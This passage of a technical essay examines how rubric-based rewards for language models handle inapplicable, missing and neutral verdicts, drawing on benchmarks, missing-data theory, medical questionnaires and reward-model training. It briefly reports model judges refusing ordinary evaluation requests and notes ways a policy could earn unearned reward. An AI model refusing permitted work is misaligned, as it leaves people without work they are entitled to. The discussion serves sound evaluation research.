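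If no positive criterion applies, the divisor is zero. *PRBench* avoids this by giving every prompt at least one positive criterion, which works because its judge must mark each criterion as met or not met. If a judge can also answer "not applicable", all of a rubric's positive criteria may be inapplicable to a particular response. The later version of Rao and Callison-Burch's framework has a separate formula for rubrics that contain only penalties. One simple formula would start at 1 and subtract the share of the penalty weight that the response incurred. But a response that incurred no penalties would then get full marks even if it did nothing useful, and it would outrank B in the five-criterion example.

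Another approach avoids the division by giving no credit to an answer that breaks a prohibition. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems that audit patient records, and reported a stricter accuracy that counts a correct verdict only if the investigation broke none of its "must not" rules. The stricter accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower than ordinary accuracy and changed the systems' ranking.

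When no criterion applies, the rescaled score is zero divided by zero. Code that returns 0 to avoid an error wrongly ranks the response with those that failed every criterion, and returning 1 wrongly ranks it with those that met them all. The response should have no score, and the developer should leave it out of any comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch's sample code allows for a missing score and prints "n/a". If responses often have no applicable criteria, the rubric probably doesn't suit the prompts.

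### Prohibitions met by default

In an example from the judge's instructions in *RuACT*, the criterion "Does not mention strawberries" counts as present for the response "Apples are red". This is literally correct, but it gives a response full marks on a prohibition whenever the subject doesn't come up.

If a criterion that does not apply is still scored, the credit it brings depends on whether the author wrote it as a positive criterion or a penalty. Suppose a response has no references and meets three of four other criteria, each weighted +1. If the fifth criterion is "contains no invented references", with a weight of +1, the response scores 0.80. If it is "contains an invented reference", with a weight of −1, the response scores 0.75. An invented reference would lower these scores to 0.60 and 0.50. *PRBench* includes an alternative score that adjusts for the lowest possible result on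 each prompt, partly to make such wordings more comparable. The standard adjustment subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. Both versions then score 0.80 without references and 0.60 with an invented one. The scores match only because both wordings now give credit for a criterion that does not apply.

Such credit can make a rubric look more demanding than it is. In the cancer-care benchmark, two of the five dimensions mainly check that a response avoids unsupported claims and unsafe advice. Overall scores for the 30 models ranged from 73.5 to 97.1 on these two dimensions, compared with 29.8 to 85.6 for decision quality. Replacing the normal request with a detailed checklist improved decision quality but worsened faithfulness to the evidence and safety. This fits the idea that responses with more content have more chances to break a rule, although the checklist could also have caused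 errors in other ways. Violations were also frequent despite high average scores. When the task was to stage the cancer, the median model broke at least one safety criterion in 87.7% of cases.

It would be a mistake to mask every prohibition that a response never came close to breaking. "Does not reveal the patient's name" applies to any response about that patient, and a response that leaves the name out satisfies it. "Contains no invented references", however, measures little in a response that has no references. A developer could write it as a penalty, which deducts nothing when there are no references, or apply it only to responses that have them.

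The words "does not mention" don't always signal a prohibition. One medical rubric in *RuACT* has the item "Does not mention the risk of misidentifying the inheritance pattern as autosomal" under the title "Cautions Misidentification". The title suggests that omitting the risk is the fault. A developer who masked this item because the response didn't mention the risk would be excusing that omission.

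Failed outputs can also earn accidental credit. If *RuACT*'s training code finds no usable answer, it marks every criterion "not present". With positive criteria the result is 0, which is fair for a response that didn't answer. But the empty response also avoids every penalty, so it scores higher than an attempt that meets no positive criteria and makes one penalized error. The paper's reweighting baseline gives positive credit for avoided penalties, so an empty response could score above 0 there.

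### What existing systems do

| Source | Situation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch | The judge answers "not applicable" or "cannot assess" | Masks and rescales by default; the developer can choose ZERO, PARTIAL or FAIL |
| The cancer-care benchmark | The patient's record does not support a conditional criterion | Leaves it out of the rubric; the *n* applicable criteria get 100/*n* points each |
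| *MBABench-2.0* | The criterion does not apply to the task | Masks it and rescales within its category |
| *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* | A response has no valid score on the criterion | Fills in the average of the valid scores; weights stay fixed |
| *RuACT*, reweighting baseline | A verdict is missing | Masks and rescales |
| *RuACT*, training judge | The response contains no usable answer | Marks every criterion "not present" |
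| Chatrath and colleagues | The patient record does not settle the question | "Indeterminate" is a possible answer, which can be right or wrong |

Rescaling is the most common treatment here, but it works differently across rows. The cancer-care benchmark and *MBABench-2.0* decide which criteria apply to each case or task, so all responses to it have the same divisor. The ranking problems described above arise when the divisor can change from one response to the next, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's framework and *RuACT*'s baseline.

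### What a neutral verdict is worth

A neutral verdict, unlike "not applicable", always needs a number. Most developers would choose 0.5, but the choice involves a judgment about how much consistency matters. Suppose one response is neutral on two equally weighted criteria, while another meets the first and fails the second. If neutral is worth 0.5, they tie. A lower value favors the uneven response, and a higher value favors the consistent one. A developer who prefers two adequate sections to one excellent and one useless section should score neutral above 0.5.

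The Job Descriptive Index, a job-satisfaction questionnaire from 1969, gives its middle answer less than half credit. Workers answer "yes", "no" or "?" to short descriptions of their job. A favorable answer scores 3 and an unfavorable one 0. A "?" scores only 1 because dissatisfied workers had tended to choose it more often than satisfied ones. The cancer-care benchmark also places omissions a third of the way up its scale, scoring them 0, where an error scores −0.5 and a met criterion scores 1.

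If people have also given overall scores, a developer can use them to estimate the value of partial credit. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to chemistry questions, because the data listed verdicts and totals but not the points for each criterion. They fitted a regression of the totals on the verdicts. For one explanation, a full answer was worth an estimated 1.97 points and a partial one 0.99. For another, the estimates were 2.04 and 1.02, so the graders had evidently given partial explanations half the credit in both cases.

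Recognizing partial work was harder than deciding how many points it should earn. On the first of those partial-credit criteria, the model judge agreed with the human grader on only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where the grader had not. One possible reason is that "full" and "partial" were separate yes-or-no criteria, and a full explanation also contains a partial one. A student credited for both would get three points instead of two. A single criterion with three levels avoids this double counting.

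The middle option on a scale is sometimes the best one. CHARM-100 has a criterion on response length with the options "too brief", "just right" and "too verbose". "Just right" is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, so giving the middle option 0.5 would penalize responses of the right length.

A noncommittal answer can deserve full marks too. The systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested had to answer "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for cases that remain medically ambiguous after a full review. If the reference verdict is "indeterminate", a confident "yes" is wrong. Awarding half a mark for every "indeterminate" answer would undervalue correct ones and reward systems for avoiding answerable questions. All 16 systems more often gave a definite answer when they should have deferred than deferred when they should have given a definite answer.

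Developers can collect verdicts first and choose a number for "neutral" later. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions, with "neutral" as a separate label for ambiguous steps. This let the researchers count neutral steps as good or bad when they scored a solution. A rubric developer can likewise store "neutral" as a label and compute the rewards with several values, such as 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67. If the highest-scoring response to a prompt changes with the value, the choice of number determines what the policy learns from that prompt, and people should compare those responses directly.

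## Checking whether left-out criteria bias the score

Rescaling in effect gives a response its own average score on every left-out criterion. This average is a guess at how the response would have done, and it can be consistently too high or too low. The size of the error depends mostly on why the verdict is missing.

### Why a verdict is missing

Work by the statistician Donald Rubin in the 1970s led to a standard division of missing data into three kinds. All three can arise when a judge checks whether a response "cites its sources accurately".

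| Kind | What the chance of a missing verdict depends on | Citation example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the response | The judge's connection fails on one request in fifty |
| Missing at random | Only things the developer has observed | The judge skips the citation check on answers over 2,000 words, and the developer knows how long each answer is |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, even after taking the observed data into account | The judge answers "cannot assess" when it can't find a source, and invented sources are the hardest to find |

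"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps can follow a strict pattern. The developer just has to be able to see the pattern and allow for it, for example by comparing long answers only with other long answers.

Missing verdicts bias the score most when they are not missing at random. In the earlier five-criterion example, the response that cites a nonexistent study scores 0.60. If the judge can't trace the study and answers "cannot assess", rescaling raises the score to 0.75, only 0.05 below what the response would have earned with a real reference. This bias can't be detected from the scores alone, because the verdicts that would show it are missing. Someone has to trace the sources in a sample of the "cannot assess" cases.

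Model judges do leave such gaps. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether judges give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. One task asked them to pick the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The paper warns that such verdicts are not missing at random, because judges are most likely to refuse on sensitive topics. A medical evaluation that ignored the refusals would therefore underrepresent those topics.

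"Not applicable" doesn't fit any row of the table, because all three kinds involve a value that exists but wasn't observed. An answer without citations has no citation accuracy, and asking how accurate its citations would have been means asking about a different answer. Clinical trials have the same difficulty with patients who die before the last follow-up, whose quality of life at that point is undefined. Unlike a score filled in for "cannot assess", one filled in for "not applicable" has no true value to match, so the developer is choosing a rule for comparing different kinds of responses.

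The absence can still be related to quality. *Development and psychometric testing of the clinical networks engagement tool* describes a questionnaire about how engaged people are in health-care networks. "Not applicable" answers were more common on items meant to measure higher levels of engagement, and support staff and stakeholders gave more of them than leaders and members did. The researchers compared four ways of handling these answers: removing them, moving them to the bottom of the scale, moving them to the middle, and estimating them statistically. In their first analysis, they kept "not applicable" as a separate answer. Removing it for the later analyses cut the sample from 424 people to 310, and those who remained were probably more engaged than those removed.

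### When the remaining criteria can stand in for the rest

Health researchers usually prorate a questionnaire only if the person has answered enough of it. Under the common half rule, if someone has answered at least half of the items on a scale, the average of those answers replaces the missing ones. Otherwise the scale gets no score. The scoring manual for the EORTC QLQ-C30, a widely used cancer questionnaire, applies this rule to each scale.

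The half rule limits noise by preventing one or two verdicts from determining a whole score. It does less to limit bias, because it depends only on how many items are missing, not which ones. Suppose a policy's answers meet each of four criteria 90% of the time and a fifth, the citation criterion, 30% of the time. Their average score is 0.78 on the full rubric, but 0.90 if the citation verdict is missing. Four of the five criteria remain, so the half rule is easily satisfied, even though the average has risen by 0.12 without any improvement in the answers.

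Leaving out a criterion shifts the expected score even if the verdict is missing because of a failed connection. Losing one of the four easy criteria lowers the expected score by 0.03, while losing a harder one raises it. These errors would cancel over many responses if every criterion were equally likely to drop out, but that is rarely the case. Citation checks need outside evidence and apply only to some answers, so they will be missing more often than a check on tone.

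Averaging the remaining criteria is therefore fairly safe if the missing criteria are about as hard as the others, or at least if all criteria are about equally likely to be missing, and if whether a criterion is missing doesn't depend on how well the response would have done on it. Deciding applicability once per prompt avoids most of the bias within a group, since every response loses the same criteria.

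Mazza, Enders and Ruehlman (2015), in *Addressing Item-Level Missing Data*, tested proration in simulations and found bias even when answers were missing completely at random. They explain that proration makes strict assumptions about the items' averages and how the items vary together. They advised researchers to use full information maximum likelihood instead, which estimates averages and relationships for a whole sample from all the answers that are present. That is good advice for studying a population, but it doesn't solve the problem for a reward, which needs a score for each response.

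The most relevant evidence for rubrics comes from Yazdani and colleagues, although they weren't studying proration. They took responses with a complete set of verdicts, hid one verdict at a time and tried to predict it. Their measure was the chance that a method gives a higher prediction to a criterion that was met than to one that wasn't, so guessing scores 50%. These are averages over four datasets:

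| Basis of the prediction | Correct ordering across all criteria and responses |
|---|---|
| The average of the response's other verdicts | 69.3% |
| The prompt and the criterion's text, without the response's other verdicts | 74.1% |
| Both, combined with item response theory | 79.5% |

The first row is the prediction implied by rescaling. Predictions based only on the criterion's requirements, with no information about the response, were better because criteria differ so much in difficulty. When the researchers compared responses on a single criterion, which holds difficulty constant, the average of the other verdicts did as well as the full model, but 65.8% is still weak. So rescaling predicts which responses would have met a missing criterion about as well as the full model does, but it is poor at predicting how many would have. The experiment also covered only criteria that had verdicts,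 so it didn't test how well any method handles criteria that don't apply.

### When "not relevant" gets the best mark

Dermatologists have argued about this choice, which can affect treatment decisions. The Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI) questionnaire has ten questions about how a skin disease has affected the past week. Answers run from "not at all", worth 0, to "very much", worth 3, so the worst possible total is 30. Eight of the questions, including the ones on sport, work and sexual difficulties, also offer "not relevant". The official instructions on Cardiff University's *Dermatology Life Quality Index* page score "not relevant" as 0, the same as "not at all". In reward terms, this is a fixed fill at the full mark, because 0 is the best score.

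Many national guidelines define moderate-to-severe psoriasis partly by a Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI) score above 10, and use that definition to decide who can have stronger drugs. Someone who has given up swimming because of their skin might tick "not relevant" for sport and score up to three points lower as a result.

"Not relevant" is a common answer. HealthDay (2019) reported on a study by John Barbieri and Joel Gelfand in which 24% of 1,733 American respondents with psoriasis had ticked it at least once. Among the 532 whose total was above 5, the share was 37%, even though each "not relevant" adds nothing to the total, which should make such patients rarer among high scorers. In Germany the share was 48% of 1,243 patients. Barbieri and Gelfand also found that patients who ticked "not relevant" had more severe disease than those who ticked "not at all", yet the official scoring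 gives both answers the same number.

Rencz, Gulácsi and colleagues (2018), in *Proposal of a new scoring formula for the Dermatology Life Quality Index*, suggested a correction called the DLQI-R. If *n* is the number of "not relevant" answers, then

$$\text{DLQI-R} = \text{DLQI} \times \frac{10}{10 - n}$$

This is masking with rescaling. A patient with 9 points and two "not relevant" answers goes from 9 to 11.25 and crosses the threshold.

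A later paper, *DLQI-R scoring improves the discriminatory power of the Dermatology Life Quality Index* (Rencz, Gulácsi and colleagues), applied the formula to a larger set of patients with psoriasis and two rarer skin diseases.

| Patients | Number | With at least one "not relevant" | Mean DLQI | Mean DLQI-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis, first paper | 242 | 104 | 9.99 | 11.0 |
| Three diseases, later paper | 637 | 261 | 6.13 | 6.91 |
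| The 261 affected patients only | 261 | 261 | 6.51 | 8.41 |

The average shift looks small because most patients had no "not relevant" answers, so their scores didn't change. Among the 261 patients with at least one, the average shift was almost two points, and 60 of them moved to a different severity band. In the first paper, eight more patients out of 242 met the combined threshold for severe disease.

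It is less clear that the new scores are better. In the first paper, the correlation with a clinical measure of psoriasis severity rose from 0.57 to 0.59, and the correlation with a general health questionnaire went from −0.54 to −0.58. Both changes are slight improvements. The later paper uses Shannon's index, which measures how widely answers spread over the available categories, and reports that the DLQI-R discriminates better between patients. For single questions this result was guaranteed, because splitting one category into "not at all" and "not relevant" always raises the index if patients use both. The spread of the total scores also rose, from 3.97 to 4.09, but random noise can widen a spread too. Rencz and colleagues mention an American study that did not recommend the DLQI-R and called for more refinement and validation.

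The formula can also produce extreme scores. About 0.8% of the 637 patients ticked "not relevant" on all eight questions that allowed it. Their DLQI-R depends only on the other two answers, each multiplied by five. A patient who scores 4 out of 6 on those two questions goes from 4, a "small effect" in the official bands, to 20, a "very large effect". The half rule would have left this patient without a score. In the first paper, Rencz and colleagues' results held when they allowed at most two or three "not relevant" answers.

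### The defense of the original scoring

In a 2018 editorial, *What do scores mean?*, Finlay and Sampogna defend the original scoring of the DLQI, which Finlay helped create. They disclose that he shares the DLQI copyright and receives royalties. They say the developers considered the same correction in the early 1990s and rejected it as too complicated for a busy clinic. They also argue that "not relevant" can be a true zero, because a patient who has no interest in sport, and wouldn't have any with healthy skin, has lost nothing.

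They also argue that, because thousands of articles use the simple sum, changing the formula would make new studies hard to compare with old ones. A new score would also need its own validation and severity bands. They think the real fault lies with guidelines that turn an approximate score into a strict cut-off, and that a doctor should be free to treat a patient who scores 9.

Complexity is not an issue for rewards because a program does the calculation, and even on paper Rencz and colleagues put it at under a minute. The appeal to judgment doesn't apply at all, because no doctor interprets a reward before GRPO uses it to update the policy. The concern about comparability is valid. A developer who changes the encoding halfway through a project can't compare rewards from before and after the change, and should recompute the old ones from stored verdicts.

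The argument about true zeros is the strongest, and it holds for some patients. But someone who never played sport and someone who had to stop both tick "not relevant", and no single number suits them both. Rescaling overstates the disease's effect on the first person, while the official score of 0 understates its effect on the second. The DLQI separates these cases for work but not for sport. Question 7 first asks whether the skin disease has prevented the patient from working or studying, and "yes" scores the maximum of 3, while "not relevant" scores 0.

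### When no activity gets the worst mark

The Female Sexual Function Index (FSFI) has the opposite error. It has 19 questions about the past four weeks, and higher scores mean better function. Fifteen of them include an option for women who had no sexual activity or did not attempt intercourse. That option scores 0, one point below the answer that indicates the most severe problem.

The full scale goes up to 36, and clinicians commonly treat scores of 26.55 or less as a sign of possible dysfunction. A woman who had no sexual activity in those four weeks, perhaps because she was ill or her partner was traveling, scores zero for arousal, lubrication, orgasm and pain. Even if she reports the highest possible desire and is fully satisfied with her relationship and her sex life, she gets only 6 points for desire and 4 for satisfaction. Her total of 10 is far below the cut-off, whatever her actual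 function is.

Meyer-Bahlburg and Dolezal (2007), in *The Female Sexual Function Index*, criticized this scoring for treating the absence of activity as dysfunction. The scoring does much less harm in a trial that enrolls only sexually active women, where zeros are rare. That restriction is a form of prompt-level applicability because it ensures that the questions apply before anyone answers them. The harm comes from using the same form and cut-off in a general population. A rubric that fails every answer without citations, whatever the prompt, has the same problem.

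### Scoring responses on different sets of criteria

Item response theory offers a way to compare people who answered different questions. The Rasch model described earlier is its simplest form. For criteria that a response either meets or fails, a common version is

$$P_{ij} = F\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that response *i* meets criterion *j*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is the quality of the response. The difficulty *b<sub>j</sub>* is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>* sets how sharply that chance rises with quality, and *F* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A response's score is the value of *z<sub>i</sub>* that makes its observed verdicts most probable, and criteria without a verdict don't enter the calculation.

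Suppose two responses each meet three of their four applicable criteria. Rescaling gives both a score of 0.75. Under the Rasch model, if the first response's criteria have a difficulty of −1 and the second's have a difficulty of 1, their estimated qualities are 0.10 and 2.10. The second estimate is higher because that response met the same share of harder criteria.

The method can also pull scores toward zero when few criteria apply. Yazdani and colleagues, who use item response theory to compute rewards, assume that quality follows a bell curve around zero, then adjust each response's estimate based on its verdicts. With a standard bell curve and Rasch criteria of difficulty 0, a response that meets its only applicable criterion gets 0.40, and one that meets five out of five gets 1.18. Rescaling would give both full marks. Starting from the bell curve reduces the noise from responses with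 few applicable criteria, but it also ranks a short answer that needed no citations and did everything else right below an equally good answer that met more criteria.

#### What happened when researchers tried it

In *A Rasch model analysis of two interpretations of 'not relevant' responses*, Rencz, Mitev and colleagues (2021) fitted a Rasch model to the DLQI answers of 425 Hungarian patients with psoriasis, once with "not relevant" scored as 0 and once with those answers left out.

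| | Scored as 0 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that don't fit the model | 3 | 0 |
| Questions whose answer options are out of order | 3 | 1 |
| Questions that work differently for men and women | 6 | 4 |
| Questions that work differently for younger and older patients | 3 | 3 |
| Reliability | 0.910 | 0.914 |

The three questions that didn't fit, on sport, work and sexual difficulties, also drew the most "not relevant" answers. Part of the improvement from leaving those answers out could be an artifact, because a misfit is harder to detect with less data. The improvement for sport seems real, because a measure of misfit that should be near 1, and that doesn't simply grow with the sample, fell from 1.38 to 0.97. The measure barely changed for the other two questions.

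Scoring "not relevant" as no effect also distorted the estimate of how readily skin disease interferes with sport. When Rencz and colleagues left those answers out, the sport question's difficulty fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while most other questions became slightly more difficult. Giving full marks for inapplicable criteria would cause a similar distortion in a rubric, making the citation criterion look easier than it is.

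These results only partly support the DLQI-R, although the paper presents them as support for it. The Rasch model, unlike the DLQI-R, accounts for the difficulty of the missing questions. Patients have to be more severely affected to report work or sexual difficulties than to report most other problems. Replacing missing answers about these difficulties with an average of the answers to easier questions therefore probably overstates the harm, while the original scoring probably understates it.

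In *Practical methods for dealing with 'not applicable' item responses*, Holman, Glas and colleagues (2004) compared four ways to handle questions about activities that people had never done and couldn't say whether they were able to do. They used 392 people's answers to 32 questions from a Dutch project that measures disability through everyday activities. The four approaches were: filling in a value fixed in advance, borrowing values from other respondents' answers, treating the question as if nobody had asked it, and modeling each person's tendency to answer as a separate trait. The last three gave very similar estimates. The fixed value gave substantially different ones, and the researchers rejected it for their project.

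The agreement between leaving questions out and modeling the tendency to answer is evidence that "not applicable" was not strongly tied to disability, since the two methods would probably have diverged if it had been. But the finding covers only these activities and these people, who had no reason to make questions inapplicable.

#### What the method assumes

Item response theory assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. If accuracy and citation style are separate skills, a good record on one is a poor basis for scoring the other. The theory also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. Three criteria about the same reference break this assumption, because one invented study fails all three and is counted as three separate pieces of evidence. Finally, each criterion has to work the same way for all responses. In the DLQI, four questions still worked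 differently for men and women after the correction.

In practice, questions often fail these tests. In *The AMC Linear Disability Score project in a population requiring residential care*, Holman, Lindeboom and colleagues (2004) collected answers from 555 people to 160 questions from the same disability project and kept only 79. They removed 26 questions that worked differently for men and women or for people under and over 85, 26 that didn't fit the model, 28 whose answers varied too little, and one that was hard to present. A rubric written for a single prompt never gets this kind of testing.

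Yazdani and colleagues make up for the lack of trial data by training a network to predict difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and they update it as the policy changes. Its predicted difficulties had rank correlations of only 0.38 to 0.48 with the observed ones. Still, a Qwen3.5-4B policy trained on the resulting rewards met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the usual weighted average, although each condition had only one training run.

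They also used the model to judge fewer criteria. After each verdict, their system picks the unjudged criterion that should reveal the most about the current responses. With half the criteria judged, the trained policy came within 0.1 points of one trained the ordinary way with the full rubric. The missing verdicts are missing at random, since the system chooses which criteria to skip based only on the text and the verdicts it already has.

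Leaving out a criterion is much more likely to bias the score when the response determines whether the criterion applies. If a response avoids citations, for example, the calculation would look the same, but the model wouldn't account for any link between avoiding citations and being bad at them. Yazdani and colleagues also haven't tested their method with "not applicable" verdicts. Their judge answers only yes or no, and avoiding an error counts as a success.

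### A sensitivity check for a reward

A developer can find out how much the encoding matters without deciding which encoding is right. They can recompute the rewards with the left-out criteria set to their worst, middle and best values, and see which rankings change. For a penalty, the worst value assumes that the response made the error.

For example, a grader might use a rubric with five equally weighted criteria to score four responses to the same prompt. The first three criteria always apply. The fourth is whether any dose calculation is correct, and the fifth is whether the citations are accurate.

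| Response | Criteria 1–3 | Calculation | Citations | Worst fill | Middle fill | Best fill | Rescaled | Criteria 1–3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 of 3 met | N/A | N/A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X | 3 of 3 met | Met | Not met | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Y | 2 of 3 met | Met | N/A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Z | 1 of 3 met | Met | Met | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

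X never ranks below Y and always beats Z, so the encoding hardly affects those comparisons. W, however, moves from joint last to first depending on the encoding. The worst fill puts its reward below the group's average, so training would discourage it, while under any other treatment in the table training would reinforce it. The choice of encoding matters little if this happens on one prompt in a hundred, but if it happens on a third of them, the encoding shapes much of what the policy learns, and the developer should read some of the affected responses before choosing.

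For "not applicable", the check can use the same fill for every response, because the fill is a rule that the developer will apply to all of them. "Cannot assess" needs a different check, because a verdict that the judge couldn't give still has a true value, which may be good for one response and bad for another. If W's and Y's gaps were of this kind, W's true score could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00 and Y's anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. Y might then be better than W, which none of the three fills would reveal. With such gaps, the ranking of two responses is certain only if the lowest possible score of one is above the highest possible score of the other.

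The last column of the table compares the responses on the criteria that apply to all of them. W and X tie there, so W's lead of 0.20 under rescaling comes entirely from the two criteria that apply to X but not to W.

*Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* scored 132 chatbot answers to dental patients' questions and left inapplicable items out of each answer's denominator. Only two answers, both from Gemini, contained tables, so only those two were scored on the items about tables and other visual displays. Gemini could therefore lose points for a badly labeled table, while the other chatbots could not because they used none. Also comparing the chatbots on just the items that applied to all of them would show whether this affected the result.

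Bellibatlu and colleagues made both checks on the judges that refused some requests. They first compared the judges on the 187 of 250 items that all of them had answered under both wordings. The estimates changed by at most 0.008, so the differences between judges did not come from their having answered different items. They then worked out the best and worst cases for Sonnet's missing verdicts, and found that its rate of agreement with itself across the two wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. Sonnet's score remains uncertain despite the first result, because a comparison on shared items can't show how a judge would have behaved on the items it refused.

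Comparing responses only on the criteria they share is better for diagnosis than for training. If X failed the citation criterion because it invented a study, comparing only the first three criteria hides that failure. Comparing each pair on its shared criteria can also produce a cycle, in which one response beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

To test whether "not applicable" judgments are related to quality, a developer can compare responses to the same prompt, checking whether those with a "not applicable" have a different average score on the shared criteria from those without one. Comparing within a prompt matters because simple questions may get both better answers and fewer citations. If responses without citations are clearly better or worse on the shared criteria, rescaling passes that difference on to the citation criterion. Finding no difference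 is weaker evidence, since a policy could write equally clear answers with and without citations and still leave citations out whenever it would have got them wrong.

All of these checks require the developer to have stored "not applicable" as its own label. *Validation of the German Normalisation Process Theory Measure G-NoMAD* describes a questionnaire about how new practices become routine in health care. The researchers told participants to tick the neutral 3 when an item did not apply, and later warned that the resulting bias might be large.

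## Training a reward model when some attributes have no label

A developer can train a reward model on stored ratings to predict the scores of new responses, instead of asking a judge about every criterion each time. A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs numbers instead of words. Researchers often call the criteria attributes, and a multi-attribute reward model outputs one number for each, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. Training reduces the squared difference between these numbers and the stored ratings, so the model also learns to predict any value the developer stored in place of a missing rating.

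*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) avoided missing labels by having at least three annotators rate each response on all five attributes. About 1,000 annotators produced 21,362 rated responses, after the researchers and their vendor discarded about half of the annotations. A complete dataset can still contain fixed scores that stand in for "not applicable". HelpSteer2's annotators gave top marks for correctness to replies without any checkable facts, and a reward model trained on the dataset also learns from those marks.

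### Blanks in merged datasets

Because ratings are expensive, developers often merge datasets that cover different attributes. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) combined its own ratings with those of an older dataset, Open Assistant. The documentation for the resulting model, NVIDIA's *Llama2-13B-SteerLM-RM*, lists nine attributes. Quality, toxicity, humor and creativity come from Open Assistant, and helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer. Every response therefore lacks at least four of the nine ratings.

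*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model trained on eight merged datasets that together cover 19 attributes. No single dataset covers more than five. Based on the listed dataset sizes, the average example has ratings for about three of the 19 attributes, so roughly five in six ratings are missing.

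A blank can mean either that nobody recorded the true value or that the attribute doesn't apply. A HelpSteer summary has no humor rating, but an annotator could read it and give one. A bedtime story has no true value for code readability, one of ArmoRM's attributes, because it contains no code. Masking leaves both kinds of blank out of training, so the model doesn't learn to tell them apart.

An attribute can also apply to a response without affecting how helpful it is. The HelpSteer paper points out that creativity and humor can improve a story but don't make a text classification more helpful. An annotator can still truthfully rate the classification 0 out of 4 for humor. In Open Assistant, humor averaged 0.72 out of 4 and had a slightly negative correlation with quality, so many of the low ratings probably went to responses that had no reason to be funny. These ratings are accurate, but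 a developer who adds humor to the reward for every prompt would penalize those responses for not being funny.

A dataset can store the distinction even if the training loss ignores it. *A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026) describes a medical model trained on several outcomes of each hospital admission, such as death or a long stay. For most outcomes, a label counts as valid if present, but for long stays, a separate column records whether the outcome is defined. The dataset stores missing labels as 0, and a mask excludes them from the loss.

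That model's main training objective uses only admissions for which every outcome is valid, so that all outcomes are measured on the same patients. Dropping the other admissions removes the problem of comparing attributes learned from different examples. The same approach would leave nothing to train on in ArmoRM's data, because no example has all 19 ratings.

### What a midpoint fill teaches the model

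Suppose the developer fills the blanks with a fixed value *m*. Take a set of examples that look alike to the model, and let *q* be the share of them that carry the fill. The true ratings of the rest average *μ*. If the model gives all of these examples the same prediction *f*, its expected squared error is, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on *f*,

$$(1-q)(f-\mu)^2 + q(f-m)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

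$$2(1-q)(f-\mu) + 2q(f-m) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = (1-q)\mu + qm$$

If 40% of the labels are missing and filled in with 0.5, responses that deserve 0.9 average 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and responses that deserve 0.2 average 0.32. The gap between good and bad responses shrinks from 0.7 to 0.42.

The formula has the same form as the one for a score with a fixed fill, except that *q* is a share of training examples rather than of a rubric's weight. The distortion therefore also affects responses to which the attribute clearly applies. For example, an answer with five accurate citations gets 0.74 for them because other answers in the training data had no citation rating.

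If every attribute had the same share of fills, the reward would shrink evenly and the ranking of responses would stay the same, but this rarely happens in merged datasets. An attribute with 40% fills loses 40% of its effective weight relative to one with no fills, whatever weights the developer chose. The ranking on a single attribute can also change if the share of fills, *q*, differs between groups of responses. For example, if the best answers, worth 0.9, come mostly from a dataset without citation ratings, 70% of their ratings might be fills. The model then learns 0.62 for them and ranks them below fully rated answers worth 0.7.

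All this assumes that the model can't tell filled examples from rated ones. If it can, it learns to predict the fill value for the filled examples and the correct value for the others. For example, *AROMMA* (2026), which trained a model to predict how molecules smell, merged a dataset of single molecules that had 152 odor labels with a dataset of molecule pairs that lacked 78 of those labels. It initially filled the gaps with zeros, which normally mean that a smell is absent. Every pair had the same 78 zeros, and pairs are easy to tell from single molecules, so the loss favored predicting that no pair has any of those smells.

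The paper describes the problem more mildly, as a lack of supervision for these labels. The solution was to train the model partly on the outputs of an existing odor model, then generate predicted labels for the whole set and train again on those. Predicted labels make sense here because a mixture has a smell whether or not anyone recorded it, but the same method would produce made-up values for attributes that don't apply.

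### Leaving blanks out of the loss

A masked loss compares predictions with ratings only where ratings exist. Let *o<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if the example has a rating *y<sub>k</sub>* for attribute *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *f<sub>k</sub>* be the prediction. Then

$$L = \frac{\sum_k o_k (f_k - y_k)^2}{\sum_k o_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = \frac{2\,o_k (f_k - y_k)}{\sum_k o_k}$$

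A blank attribute contributes zero gradient, so it doesn't push the model's prediction for that attribute up or down. In the citation example, the model learns 0.9 from the rated answers, and the blanks no longer pull its prediction toward 0.5.

Wang and colleagues ignored missing ratings in this way when training ArmoRM. They kept the underlying language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it. The 19 attributes shared no trainable parameters, so masking amounted to fitting each attribute separately on its own rated examples. When attributes share layers that are still being trained, ratings on some attributes change those layers, so predictions for an attribute left blank can drift.

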